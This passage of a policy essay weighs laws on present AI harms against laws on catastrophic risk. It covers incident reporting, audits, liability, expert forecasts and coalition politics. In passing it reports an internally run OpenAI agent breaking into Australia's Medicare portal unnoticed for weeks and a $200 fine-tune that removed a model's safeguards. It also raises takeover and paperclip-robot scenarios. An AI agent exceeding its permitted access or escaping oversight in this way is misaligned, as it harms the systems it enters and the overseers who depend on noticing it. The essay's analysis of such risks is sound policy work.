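A chatbot law that doesn't cover agents may contain tools, such as a reporting form or a right to sue, that legislators can copy into a law that does. If many of these tools also work against catastrophic risks, each law on present harms makes the next law on catastrophic risks easier to write. Arbel, Tokson and Lin make the fullest case for this view in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the law review article behind their essay on the "false choice" between addressing present harms and catastrophic risks.

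### Shared causes, shared remedies and a broader coalition

Arbel and colleagues trace many present and future dangers to the same features of the technology. Models pick up abilities that nobody programmed, their developers can't fully explain how they work, and one model can have many uses. In one experiment, researchers spent about $200 on extra training to remove the safeguards from a Meta model that had cost an estimated $5 million to train. The altered model then gave advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus. The same procedure could produce a model that writes fraudulent emails, so removable safeguards contribute to both kinds of danger. Biased hiring, however, comes from a company's own past decisions.

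Arbel and colleagues prefer a licensing law, which would require government approval before a company develops or releases an AI system. Officials who examined a model for approval could check it for bias and for weapons knowledge at the same time. But legislatures have mostly passed narrower laws on subjects like deepfakes and chatbots, which Arbel and colleagues consider insufficient on their own. Their argument for the groundwork effect is therefore most convincing for licensing laws, which hardly exist. Tokson and colleagues suggest amending earlier laws to meet new threats. That would be easy with a licensing law, but a statute against sharing sexual deepfakes contains little that legislators could adapt to an AI agent that breaks into hospital computer systems.

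Politically, the argument is that people who worry about different AI risks can form one large coalition. Arbel and colleagues compare AI with climate change, where concern about the long-term danger and concern about extreme weather tend to go together. The comparison overstates the case a little, because the same emissions cause both climate problems, whereas a parent angry about a chatbot has no particular reason to worry about pathogens. Still, the defeat of the 2025 moratorium showed that such a coalition can win when one bill threatens everyone in it.

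Europe's 2021 redraft and the backlash against Colorado's law are two reasons to think that action on one kind of risk will impede action on the other, though Arbel and colleagues see none. Neither the redraft nor the backlash has stopped a rule on frontier AI so far.

### How seven tools compare

| Tool | What it does about a present harm | What officials would need against a catastrophe | Does it transfer? |
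|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Lets staff reveal a biased program | Protection for warnings about legal but dangerous work | Fully |
| Incident reporting | Tells officials about injuries | Reports of near misses | Partly |
| Technical documentation | Describes a product's data and limits | Confidential records of models and agents' actions | Partly |
| Risk assessment | Makes a company look for errors and bias | Capability tests, and a point at which work stops | Partly |
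| Outside audits | Check a product's results | Access to unreleased models, and experts on weapons | Partly |
| Liability | Compensates victims and rewards care | Companies able to pay for the disaster | Partly |
| Content labels | Tell viewers that AI made an image | Something else entirely | Not at all |

Whistleblower protection transfers best because it works the same way whatever the danger. An engineer who knows that a hiring program rejects qualified women and one who knows that a developer skipped a weapons test both need a safe way to report what they know and protection from dismissal. But a law that protects only reports of illegal conduct will miss a lot of dangerous AI work, which is often legal. Illinois's frontier law avoids this problem by protecting employees who raise AI safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster. *Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt 2024) suggests offering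 whistleblowers financial rewards as well.

Content labels are among the least reusable tools. They help by informing people who are watching a fake video, and there is no viewer to inform when the threat is a pathogen or an AI agent that steals data. Arbel and colleagues favour a power to keep the most harmful deepfake generators off the market, which would be much more reusable because officials might use a similar power against a dangerous model.

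### Reporting accidents that hurt nobody

During an early OpenAI experiment, a programming error reversed the reward used to train a language model. The model learned to produce sexually explicit text, which OpenAI had told human raters to mark lowest. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. Arbel and colleagues think we should treat this as a major accident. The model had no users and the error hurt nobody, so a reporting rule based on injuries would not have covered it.

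Most reporting rules apply only after harm has occurred. For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and fifteen days to report other serious incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that the Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out near misses. Many countries have no such rules. Schwab and colleagues made 105 records on serious-incident reporting in twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China, and 78 of them record the absence of a rule.

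Officials could reuse the forms, deadlines and staff of an injury-based system, but they would have to make near misses trigger reports too. International aviation rules already require no-blame investigations of near misses, and the Basel II banking rules treat near misses as data for managing risk, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes near misses in its criteria for assessing AI incident reporting, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses in AI.

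A report also needs enough technical detail for someone to find the cause. The European Commission's template has fields for a product's serial or batch number and software version. These would help officials trace a faulty hiring tool, but to understand why an AI agent broke into a database, they would need a log of its actions and of any changes to its permissions. Some records that would explain a dangerous model could also help people build one, so Arbel and colleagues suggest that companies could give sensitive details only to a regulator, much as countries share nuclear information with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

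### What risk assessment brings with it

Legislators borrowed risk assessment from older fields, including the control of toxic chemicals. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, warns that they also imported its known weaknesses, or "policy baggage". One is a preference for measurable dangers. The American nuclear regulator refused to consider terrorist attacks because it could not quantify the risk. Numbers can also hide political choices. When food regulators used animal studies to estimate the danger of carcinogens to people, they settled on a conversion factor of 100, based more on intuition than on science.

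Both weaknesses already cause problems with present harms, because people disagree about what fair hiring is and no measurement will settle the question. The same would be true of catastrophic risks. California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries is as much a political choice as the factor of 100.

Risk regulation also usually assumes that a company will fix its technology and then use it, a weakness that matters more for catastrophes. An employer that finds bias in a hiring program can correct it and keep using it, but a developer whose model can guide a novice through making a pathogen may have to stop. American law is stricter with nuclear reactors and new drugs, which need approval in advance. Kaminski lists conditional licences among the tools that AI lawmakers have neglected.

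A rule that tells developers when to stop depends on the tests used to apply it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, examined the first version of Anthropic's safety policy, which the company has since revised. The policy sorted models into danger levels and required stricter safeguards at higher ones. Kasirzadeh objected that several models could each fall below a level but exceed it together, that testers can never try every possible misuse, and that the policy did too little to hold a developer accountable for placing a model too low. The first two problems would remain if a government wrote the policy, but a legislature could reduce the third by penalizing developers who misclassify their models this way.

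Audits have a similar difficulty. To audit a hiring program for bias, an auditor can compare how often it selects different groups. If it selects 100 of 200 men and 60 of 200 equally qualified women, it selects women 60% as often as men, and the auditor can calculate this without secret information. There is no such ratio for the risk of losing control of a model. Illinois's annual audits check compliance, so an auditor could confirm that a developer had followed its safety plan without finding out whether the plan would work.

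### Liability and the size of the disaster

Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets, and its model has a 0.2% chance each year of causing a $500 billion disaster. Better security would cost $50 million a year and halve that chance. It would prevent an average of $500 million of damage a year (0.1% of $500 billion), so it is well worth buying. But a court could take no more than $10 billion from the developer, so the security would save the developer an average of only $10 million a year. If liability were its only concern, the developer would not buy it.

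Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it could not pay for all the harm it might do. This problem also arises with harms short of catastrophe. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds it among young companies that sell AI legal advice, where the harm would come from bad advice.

The largest developers have more to lose. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) notes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each have net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. With $400 billion at stake, the developer in the example would save an average of $400 million a year, so it would spend the $50 million. Liability can therefore give a company reason to prevent even a very large disaster, if the company is rich enough. It would work much less well against a pandemic that cost $20 trillion, because the same company could pay for only a fiftieth of the damage.

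Insurance doesn't currently fill the gap. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover, and existing policies exclude events such as warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure. Trout proposes that governments require the few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through an insurer they own together, which would have a reason to monitor them. Trout would leave routine accidents out of the requirement, citing little evidence that the market for insuring them is failing. An insurance rule written for present harms would therefore be a poor model for one on catastrophic risks.

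Lawsuits also need a victim. The US Supreme Court held in 2021 that a risk of future harm alone does not entitle someone to sue for damages in federal court, so a near miss will rarely lead to a case. Even after a disaster, plaintiffs may struggle to prove what caused it, a problem Kaminski raises in Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*. But when a present harm and a future catastrophe have the same cause, a lawsuit over the first can provide early warning of the second. Arbel and colleagues value lawsuits partly for this warning, since courts can usually respond long before legislatures do.

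Requiring government approval for AI could lead courts to block lawsuits over AI harms. In 2008 the Supreme Court decided that federal regulation of a medical device blocked injured patients' claims under state law. Legislators who adopt licences for AI should therefore state in the law that approval does not protect a company from being sued.

### Kolt's five principles

Kolt starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, nobody can foresee its effects, and by the time the effects are clear, it is hard to change. Kolt offers five principles for dealing with rare AI disasters despite this:

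- Try to foresee and prevent large-scale harm, because no payment afterwards could make up for it.
- Use several unrelated safeguards, so that the failure of one doesn't bring down the rest.
- Choose methods that still work as AI systems become more numerous and complex.
- Keep trying out new rules and measuring how well they work.
- Give extra weight to the worst outcomes when comparing costs and benefits.

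Laws on present harms conflict most clearly with the third principle. Colorado's right to human review is reasonable for a rejected tenant, but people can't review every action of thousands of agents working at high speed. Kolt thinks regulators will need automated tools to check automated systems.

Present harms are most useful for the fourth principle. Kolt imagines a government that pays people to find flaws in AI systems, randomly offers different rewards to different groups, and plants some flaws to see whether anyone catches them. Officials could run this experiment on chatbots next year, with many flaws to count and little danger if the scheme didn't work. They can't measure whether a rule reduces catastrophes, because none have happened. A scheme that works well on common flaws might still miss rare ones, but the officials would have learned how to run it.

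The fifth principle is the most controversial. Kolt, like Arbel and colleagues, draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's account of the maximin rule, under which a government chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein considers the rule a poor guide to most policy but useful when nobody can put probabilities on a possible catastrophe. This condition excludes most present harms, since officials can, for example, count biased rejections and weigh them against the cost of a rule. Strict rules can also have terrible outcomes, such as delaying a medicine or a safety tool, so maximin doesn't always favour regulation.

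### Writing a chatbot law that others can extend

A state law on companion chatbots could require operators to report certain failures even when nobody is hurt, such as a chatbot giving a child instructions for self-harm. Legislators could later extend the law to larger dangers by adding failures such as giving instructions for making a weapon. This would create a lot of paperwork. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and its safeguards fail in one in a million, its operator will have 100 failures a day to report. Many more may go unnoticed, because a near miss has no victim to complain. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Companies will report more honestly if they don't expect punishment, but a promise not to punish them may anger victims' families.

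The state could base some duties on what tests show a system can do, instead of on its product category or the computing power used to train it. A test of manipulation, like those in Britain's persuasion research, would be relevant to both chatbots and agents. But a company can count training operations in advance, whereas it may not know the result of a capability test until it has paid for the training. It would therefore be less certain which duties apply, and a bad test could miss a dangerous model. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that regulation target uses and impact and rely on technical proxies only sparingly. That is sensible for hiring software, but a model can be dangerous before anyone uses it. Anthropic's first policy offers a compromise. It required new tests whenever training compute grew fourfold and based the safeguards on the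 results.

Technical details belong in a code that an agency can update, as in the EU, rather than in the statute. Officials can then respond to new ways around safeguards without waiting for the next legislative session. But this gives the agency a great deal of discretion. Kaminski warns that flexible rules are easier for an industry to capture, and companies usually know more about their models than the officials who write the code. Contested decisions, such as how much risk is acceptable, should therefore stay with elected legislators.

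The statute should also set dates for reviewing its definitions. California requires yearly advice on the definition of a frontier model, but a stronger law would let the agency change the definition within set limits. Regular reviews make it harder for companies to plan and give opponents more chances to weaken the law. European legislators have already reopened an act and quickly postponed duties under it.

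Finally, the agency needs staff who can test models themselves. Testers who have practised on a chatbot's self-harm safeguards could move on to its weapons safeguards, though a biologist or chemist would have to judge the answers. Good testers are expensive, AI companies will try to hire them away, and testers can do little unless the law gives them access to the models. If a state can afford only one of these measures, it should probably pay for the testers. Without them, officials would have to rely on companies to explain their near misses, run the capability tests and supply most of the expertise for the code.

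## Should present harms come first, and does the answer depend on how fast AI advances?

An agency with a few good testers still has to decide whether they should spend next month testing how a chatbot answers suicidal teenagers or what it knows about pathogens. Reusable tools make that choice easier but don't remove it. People disagree about what to choose partly because they weigh rights against numbers of lives differently, and partly because they expect dangerous AI to arrive at very different times.

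### Known victims and doubtful forecasts

Joy Buolamwini, the computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, argues in her 2023 book *Unmasking AI* that AI systems already hurting people are more dangerous than hypothetical superintelligent ones because they are real. A false match from a face recognition program can put an innocent person in jail, and a self-driving car that fails to detect a pedestrian can kill. She also fears that talk of extinction draws attention away from the people these systems harm, though surveys have found little sign that it makes the public worry less about present harms.

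Researchers can also test whether remedies for present harms work by comparing results before and after a fix, but nobody can measure a law against engineered pandemics this way. In 2018 Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru examined three companies' programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong about at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. The companies then released new versions, and a second test found that their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

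The nearly unanimous votes for California's chatbot bill suggest that voters want these laws too. AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated systems, thinks that democratic choice should carry more weight than forecasts. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), accepts that long-term risks are serious but criticises how many people calculate them. It mainly criticises longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. If someone multiplies a 1% chance of extinction by a practically infinite number of future people, the result outweighs every present concern. Loi and colleagues object that the 1% is only a personal judgement, unlike the measured frequency of heads in coin flips, and that the calculation leaves out rights and dignity because nobody can put a number on them.

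The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Insurers can estimate the risk of car crashes from past crashes, and poker players can calculate their odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor a precise model, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

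Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, this was why many scholars opposed SB 1047. As a review in Jotwell points out, their argument does not extend to laws on misinformation, deepfakes and other present harms.

### Could small harms add up to a catastrophe?

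Someone who cares only about catastrophe might still have a reason to start with present harms. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system seizing control, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

Her example is set in 2040. Deepfakes have destroyed trust in evidence, hackers have taken over badly secured household devices, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer believe official information make recovery harder, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

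One objection to Kasirzadeh's view that gradual damage to society could be existential is that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But most of those economies recovered within a few years, so the pandemic is also evidence of resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor share her concern about gradual damage but doubt that it would be existential.

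The power cut in her story would meet California's definition of a catastrophe if it caused more than $1 billion in damage. A frontier rule might prevent the attack, while better-secured devices and more trustworthy news would limit its effects, so her argument supports work on both catastrophic risks and present harms. It supports some present-harm laws much more than others, since she accepts that not every social risk has existential implications. Insecure devices matter a great deal in the 2040 scenario, while a hiring program that rejects too many women matters very little, though fairness is reason enough to fix it.

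Loi and colleagues describe a similar chain, in which human rights violations erode democracy, countries then fail to cooperate, and nobody deals with the threats to human survival. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as one through misaligned AI. If each of the three steps had a 20% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all three happening would be 0.8%. The usual AI takeover scenario also has several uncertain steps, so the length of the chain doesn't show which danger is greater.

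### Why catastrophic risks might come first

A legislature can fix a bad hiring law five years later, and a court can compensate an applicant whom a biased program rejected, but neither could do much after a disaster that killed most of the population.

This argument holds even if we count only people alive today. A 0.1% chance of a disaster that killed all of them, about 8 billion people, would amount to 8 million deaths on average. At a chance of one in ten million, the average would be 800 deaths, and present harms might well deserve priority. Loi and colleagues are right that nobody has measured which figure is closer to the truth, but that is no reason to assume the lower one. Astronomers responded to a 2% risk of impact by observing the asteroid more closely, seven years before it might have hit.

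The other main argument is that existing law already deals with many present harms. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, makes this argument in The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*. He would reserve most new AI law for leaps, meaning abilities that were previously impossible or limited to a few powerful actors. He considers deepfakes a more convincing form of an old deception, which existing laws can handle with modest changes. An AI system that helped someone without scientific training develop a biological weapon would be a leap, because only advanced state programmes could develop one before. Frazier's remedies include supervised access to biological design tools, security tests for autonomous systems, and backup infrastructure controls isolated from outside networks. He adds that broad rules on ordinary AI products hurt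 small companies most, because they can't afford compliance departments.

Frazier treats privacy as a borderline case. Privacy law mostly relies on people's consent to the collection of their data, but a model might infer from a woman's shopping that she is pregnant before she has told anyone, without any company having asked her. Frazier counts this as a leap but admits that others may see only a worse version of an old problem.

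His test has two weaknesses. First, existing law also forbids murder, hacking and biological weapons, so we can't tell which dangers need new laws just by checking whether a law already exists. It matters more whether acting after the harm is good enough. For a pandemic it clearly isn't, but it often works badly for present harms too. A rejected applicant who doesn't know that a program was involved won't sue, and no payment makes up for a child's death. Second, a danger can grow without any obvious leap. Automated hacking went from a forecast to a common problem in eight years, and a legislature waiting for a single breakthrough might not have acted in all that time.

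Narayanan and Kapoor would reply to Frazier that the best defences against misuse are outside the model. Suppliers who screen orders for dangerous biological materials can stop a terrorist whether the instructions came from a chatbot or a library. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a badly misaligned system would stay in use long enough to be trusted with anything important. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, for example, but its owner would then shut it down.

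The OpenAI agent's break-in to Australia's Medicare portal was close to this example. The damage was slight, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, and fixing the portal's flaw beforehand would have stopped the agent just as it would have stopped a human hacker. But their safeguard works only if someone is watching, and this agent was running internally, before any customer could test it on minor tasks. Nobody at the company noticed the break-in for weeks.

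In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, the two again prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong. According to a summary by Stephen Downes, they object that extraordinary interventions restrict people because of anticipated harms, burden those not directly responsible, and bypass normal government. They also discuss why governments have so far been reluctant to pay for resilience. This reluctance is a serious problem for their position, because unfunded defences can't replace rules on models.

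### When a legislature can afford to wait

The EU AI Act took slightly more than five years to go from proposal to enforcement. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The rules on present harms were no faster than those on general-purpose models. The duty to label deepfakes began the same day, and the rules on hiring software will start at least sixteen months later.

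A legislature that wants to learn from present harms first can work out how long it can wait before proposing a law on catastrophic risks:

longest safe wait = years until the dangerous capability arrives − years the law takes

If a law on catastrophic risks takes five years to come into force, and the capability it addresses arrives in ten, legislators could wait five years before proposing it. They could spend those years regulating chatbots and hiring programs, find out which reporting rules and audits work, and still have a better law in force on time. If the capability arrives in two years, a law proposed today would come into force three years late, and waiting five years first would make it eight years late.

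Faster lawmaking changes the result. California's SB 53 was introduced in January 2025 and took effect in January 2026, though it built on a bill vetoed in 2024. At that speed, legislators with a two-year deadline could wait a year before introducing a bill.

Legislators don't know when a dangerous capability will arrive. If they act now and it takes ten years, they will have to amend an ageing law, but if they wait and it takes two, they will have no law when they need one. Waiting makes sense only if the later law would be much better and the early one would be hard to correct. That could be true of a long statute covering the whole economy, but it is less likely for a short one that covers a few developers and has regular reviews.

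A short deadline also makes new laws less useful as groundwork. A chatbot law passed in 2027 would give officials little time to gain experience that could help with a danger that arrived in 2028. Existing agencies and reporting systems would matter more, because officials would have little else to use. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, describe existing regulation as often the "second-best" tool for confronting a new AI problem quickly, and better than waiting for a new policy.

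### Forecasts of 2027 and 2050

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", forecast in November 2026 that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

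Its main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR thinks Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the AI Futures Project's forecasts had hardly changed in August. Even under the project's most aggressive model, the chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November had been less than 4%. Since the forecast has changed so much in three months, it could change again.

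In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) when a commercially available system would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation and cost at most five times as much as human labour. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree that such a system exists before 2100. Assuming this happens, the median expert's date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median date is 2047.

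The table applies the formula to these dates, as if the dangerous capability arrived together with each milestone.

| When the capability arrives | Years from 2026 | Longest wait if a law takes five years | Longest wait if a law takes one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example: two years | 2 | Already three years late | 1 year |
| Example: ten years | 10 | 5 years | 9 years |
| 2027, Lifland and colleagues | 1 | Already four years late | None |
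| 2039, experts' 25% date, Forecasting Research Institute | 13 | 8 years | 12 years |
| 2047, superforecasters' median | 21 | 16 years | 20 years |
| 2050, experts' median | 24 | 19 years | 23 years |

The forecasts differ partly because they predict different milestones. A superhuman AI researcher only has to do AI research, and it could exist inside one company, however much it costs to run. The panel's system has to match professionals in law, accounting and everything else, and be available on the open market at a reasonable cost. But the different milestones can't explain the whole gap, because the AI Futures Project also expects AI to beat top experts at virtually everything much sooner than the panel expects its system to arrive.

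Neither milestone marks the point at which AI becomes dangerous. A model might be able to guide a novice through making a pathogen while still being bad at accounting, so the panel's dates probably overstate how much time legislators have. An automated researcher might do no direct harm, but it could help build a much more dangerous system within months.

Recent forecasting errors give some reason to plan for earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. The AI Futures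 Project, however, overestimated progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress at about 65% of the pace in the project's own scenario, a figure the project later raised to about 75%.

Todd also found that most forecasters had correctly predicted that AI would have little effect on employment or economic growth so far. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that society adopts new technology slowly. Slow adoption delays mass unemployment, but it gives much less protection against hacking, because one criminal group can use a new ability before most companies adopt it. Doubts about how fast AI will change the economy are therefore a weak reason to postpone rules on misuse.

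Legislators can act without deciding which forecasters are right. If they give the 2027 forecast a one in five chance and consider that milestone dangerous, then by their own estimate a law that takes five years has a one in five chance of coming years too late. That is a strong reason to work on laws for present harms and catastrophic risks at the same time, as California did in 2025. *Radical Optionality* similarly argues that governments should build the capacity to govern transformative AI now, because it may arrive within ten years and nobody knows what form it will take.

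### Agreeing on policies but not on reasons

Two groups can support the same rule for different reasons, which Stix and Maas call an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law. Such an agreement is useful when a problem is urgent and people can't settle their dispute about it soon. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, since governments could accept a list of rights without agreeing on where rights come from.

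They suggest four areas in which people with near-term and long-term concerns could cooperate: how researchers publish work that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and technology that lets the powerful monitor or manipulate people. For instance, one person may want stricter publication norms to prevent fraud, and another may want them for fear of the open release of a far more advanced system, but both can support the same review before publication.

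Stix and Maas also point to the early 2000s, when a public quarrel between the prominent scientists Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced the debate on nanotechnology to a caricature. By contrast, the scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such defences. A few chosen cases can't prove that united groups usually win, and both superpowers had their own reasons to want that treaty.

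Loi and colleagues think real dialogue is impossible while longtermist calculations dominate, because those calculations will always rank extinction above present harms. An incompletely theorized agreement avoids this problem because neither side has to accept the other's calculations. Narayanan and Kapoor think some policies would help however AI develops, including transparency requirements, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and more technical expertise in government. These policies are good candidates for such an agreement. The agreement can also be small. Connecticut, for example, chose to protect whistleblowers at frontier developers without adopting the rest of the regulatory model for frontier AI.

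Stix and Maas warn that a sloppy agreement may commit people only to something like "responsible AI development", which nobody opposes and nobody can enforce. An agreement on a certification scheme with named safety tests would be much more useful. They also warn that these agreements can break down suddenly when a new question exposes the underlying disagreement.

Open release already involves a trade-off between dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor want capable models to be widely available, so that defenders can use them and no single company becomes a point of failure, but they acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They think compromise is unlikely to work on such questions, because what protects against one danger can worsen the other. Kasirzadeh proposes that separate bodies monitor accumulating harms in each sector and share what they find, while a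 central authority oversees the most advanced AI, much as governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the sector monitors but would probably reject the central authority.

The two sides could still agree on what would change their priorities. A legislature could pass a law now whose strictest duties begin only when government testers find a specified ability, such as reliably guiding novices through making a pathogen. Legislators who expect that result in 2050 would give up little, because they would not expect the duties to apply for decades. Those who expect it in 2027 would get the protection they want. Both sides would have to trust the test, and the testers would need access to models before release. The law would also have to be in force before the result came in, because protection would come too late if the finding only started another five years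 of lawmaking.
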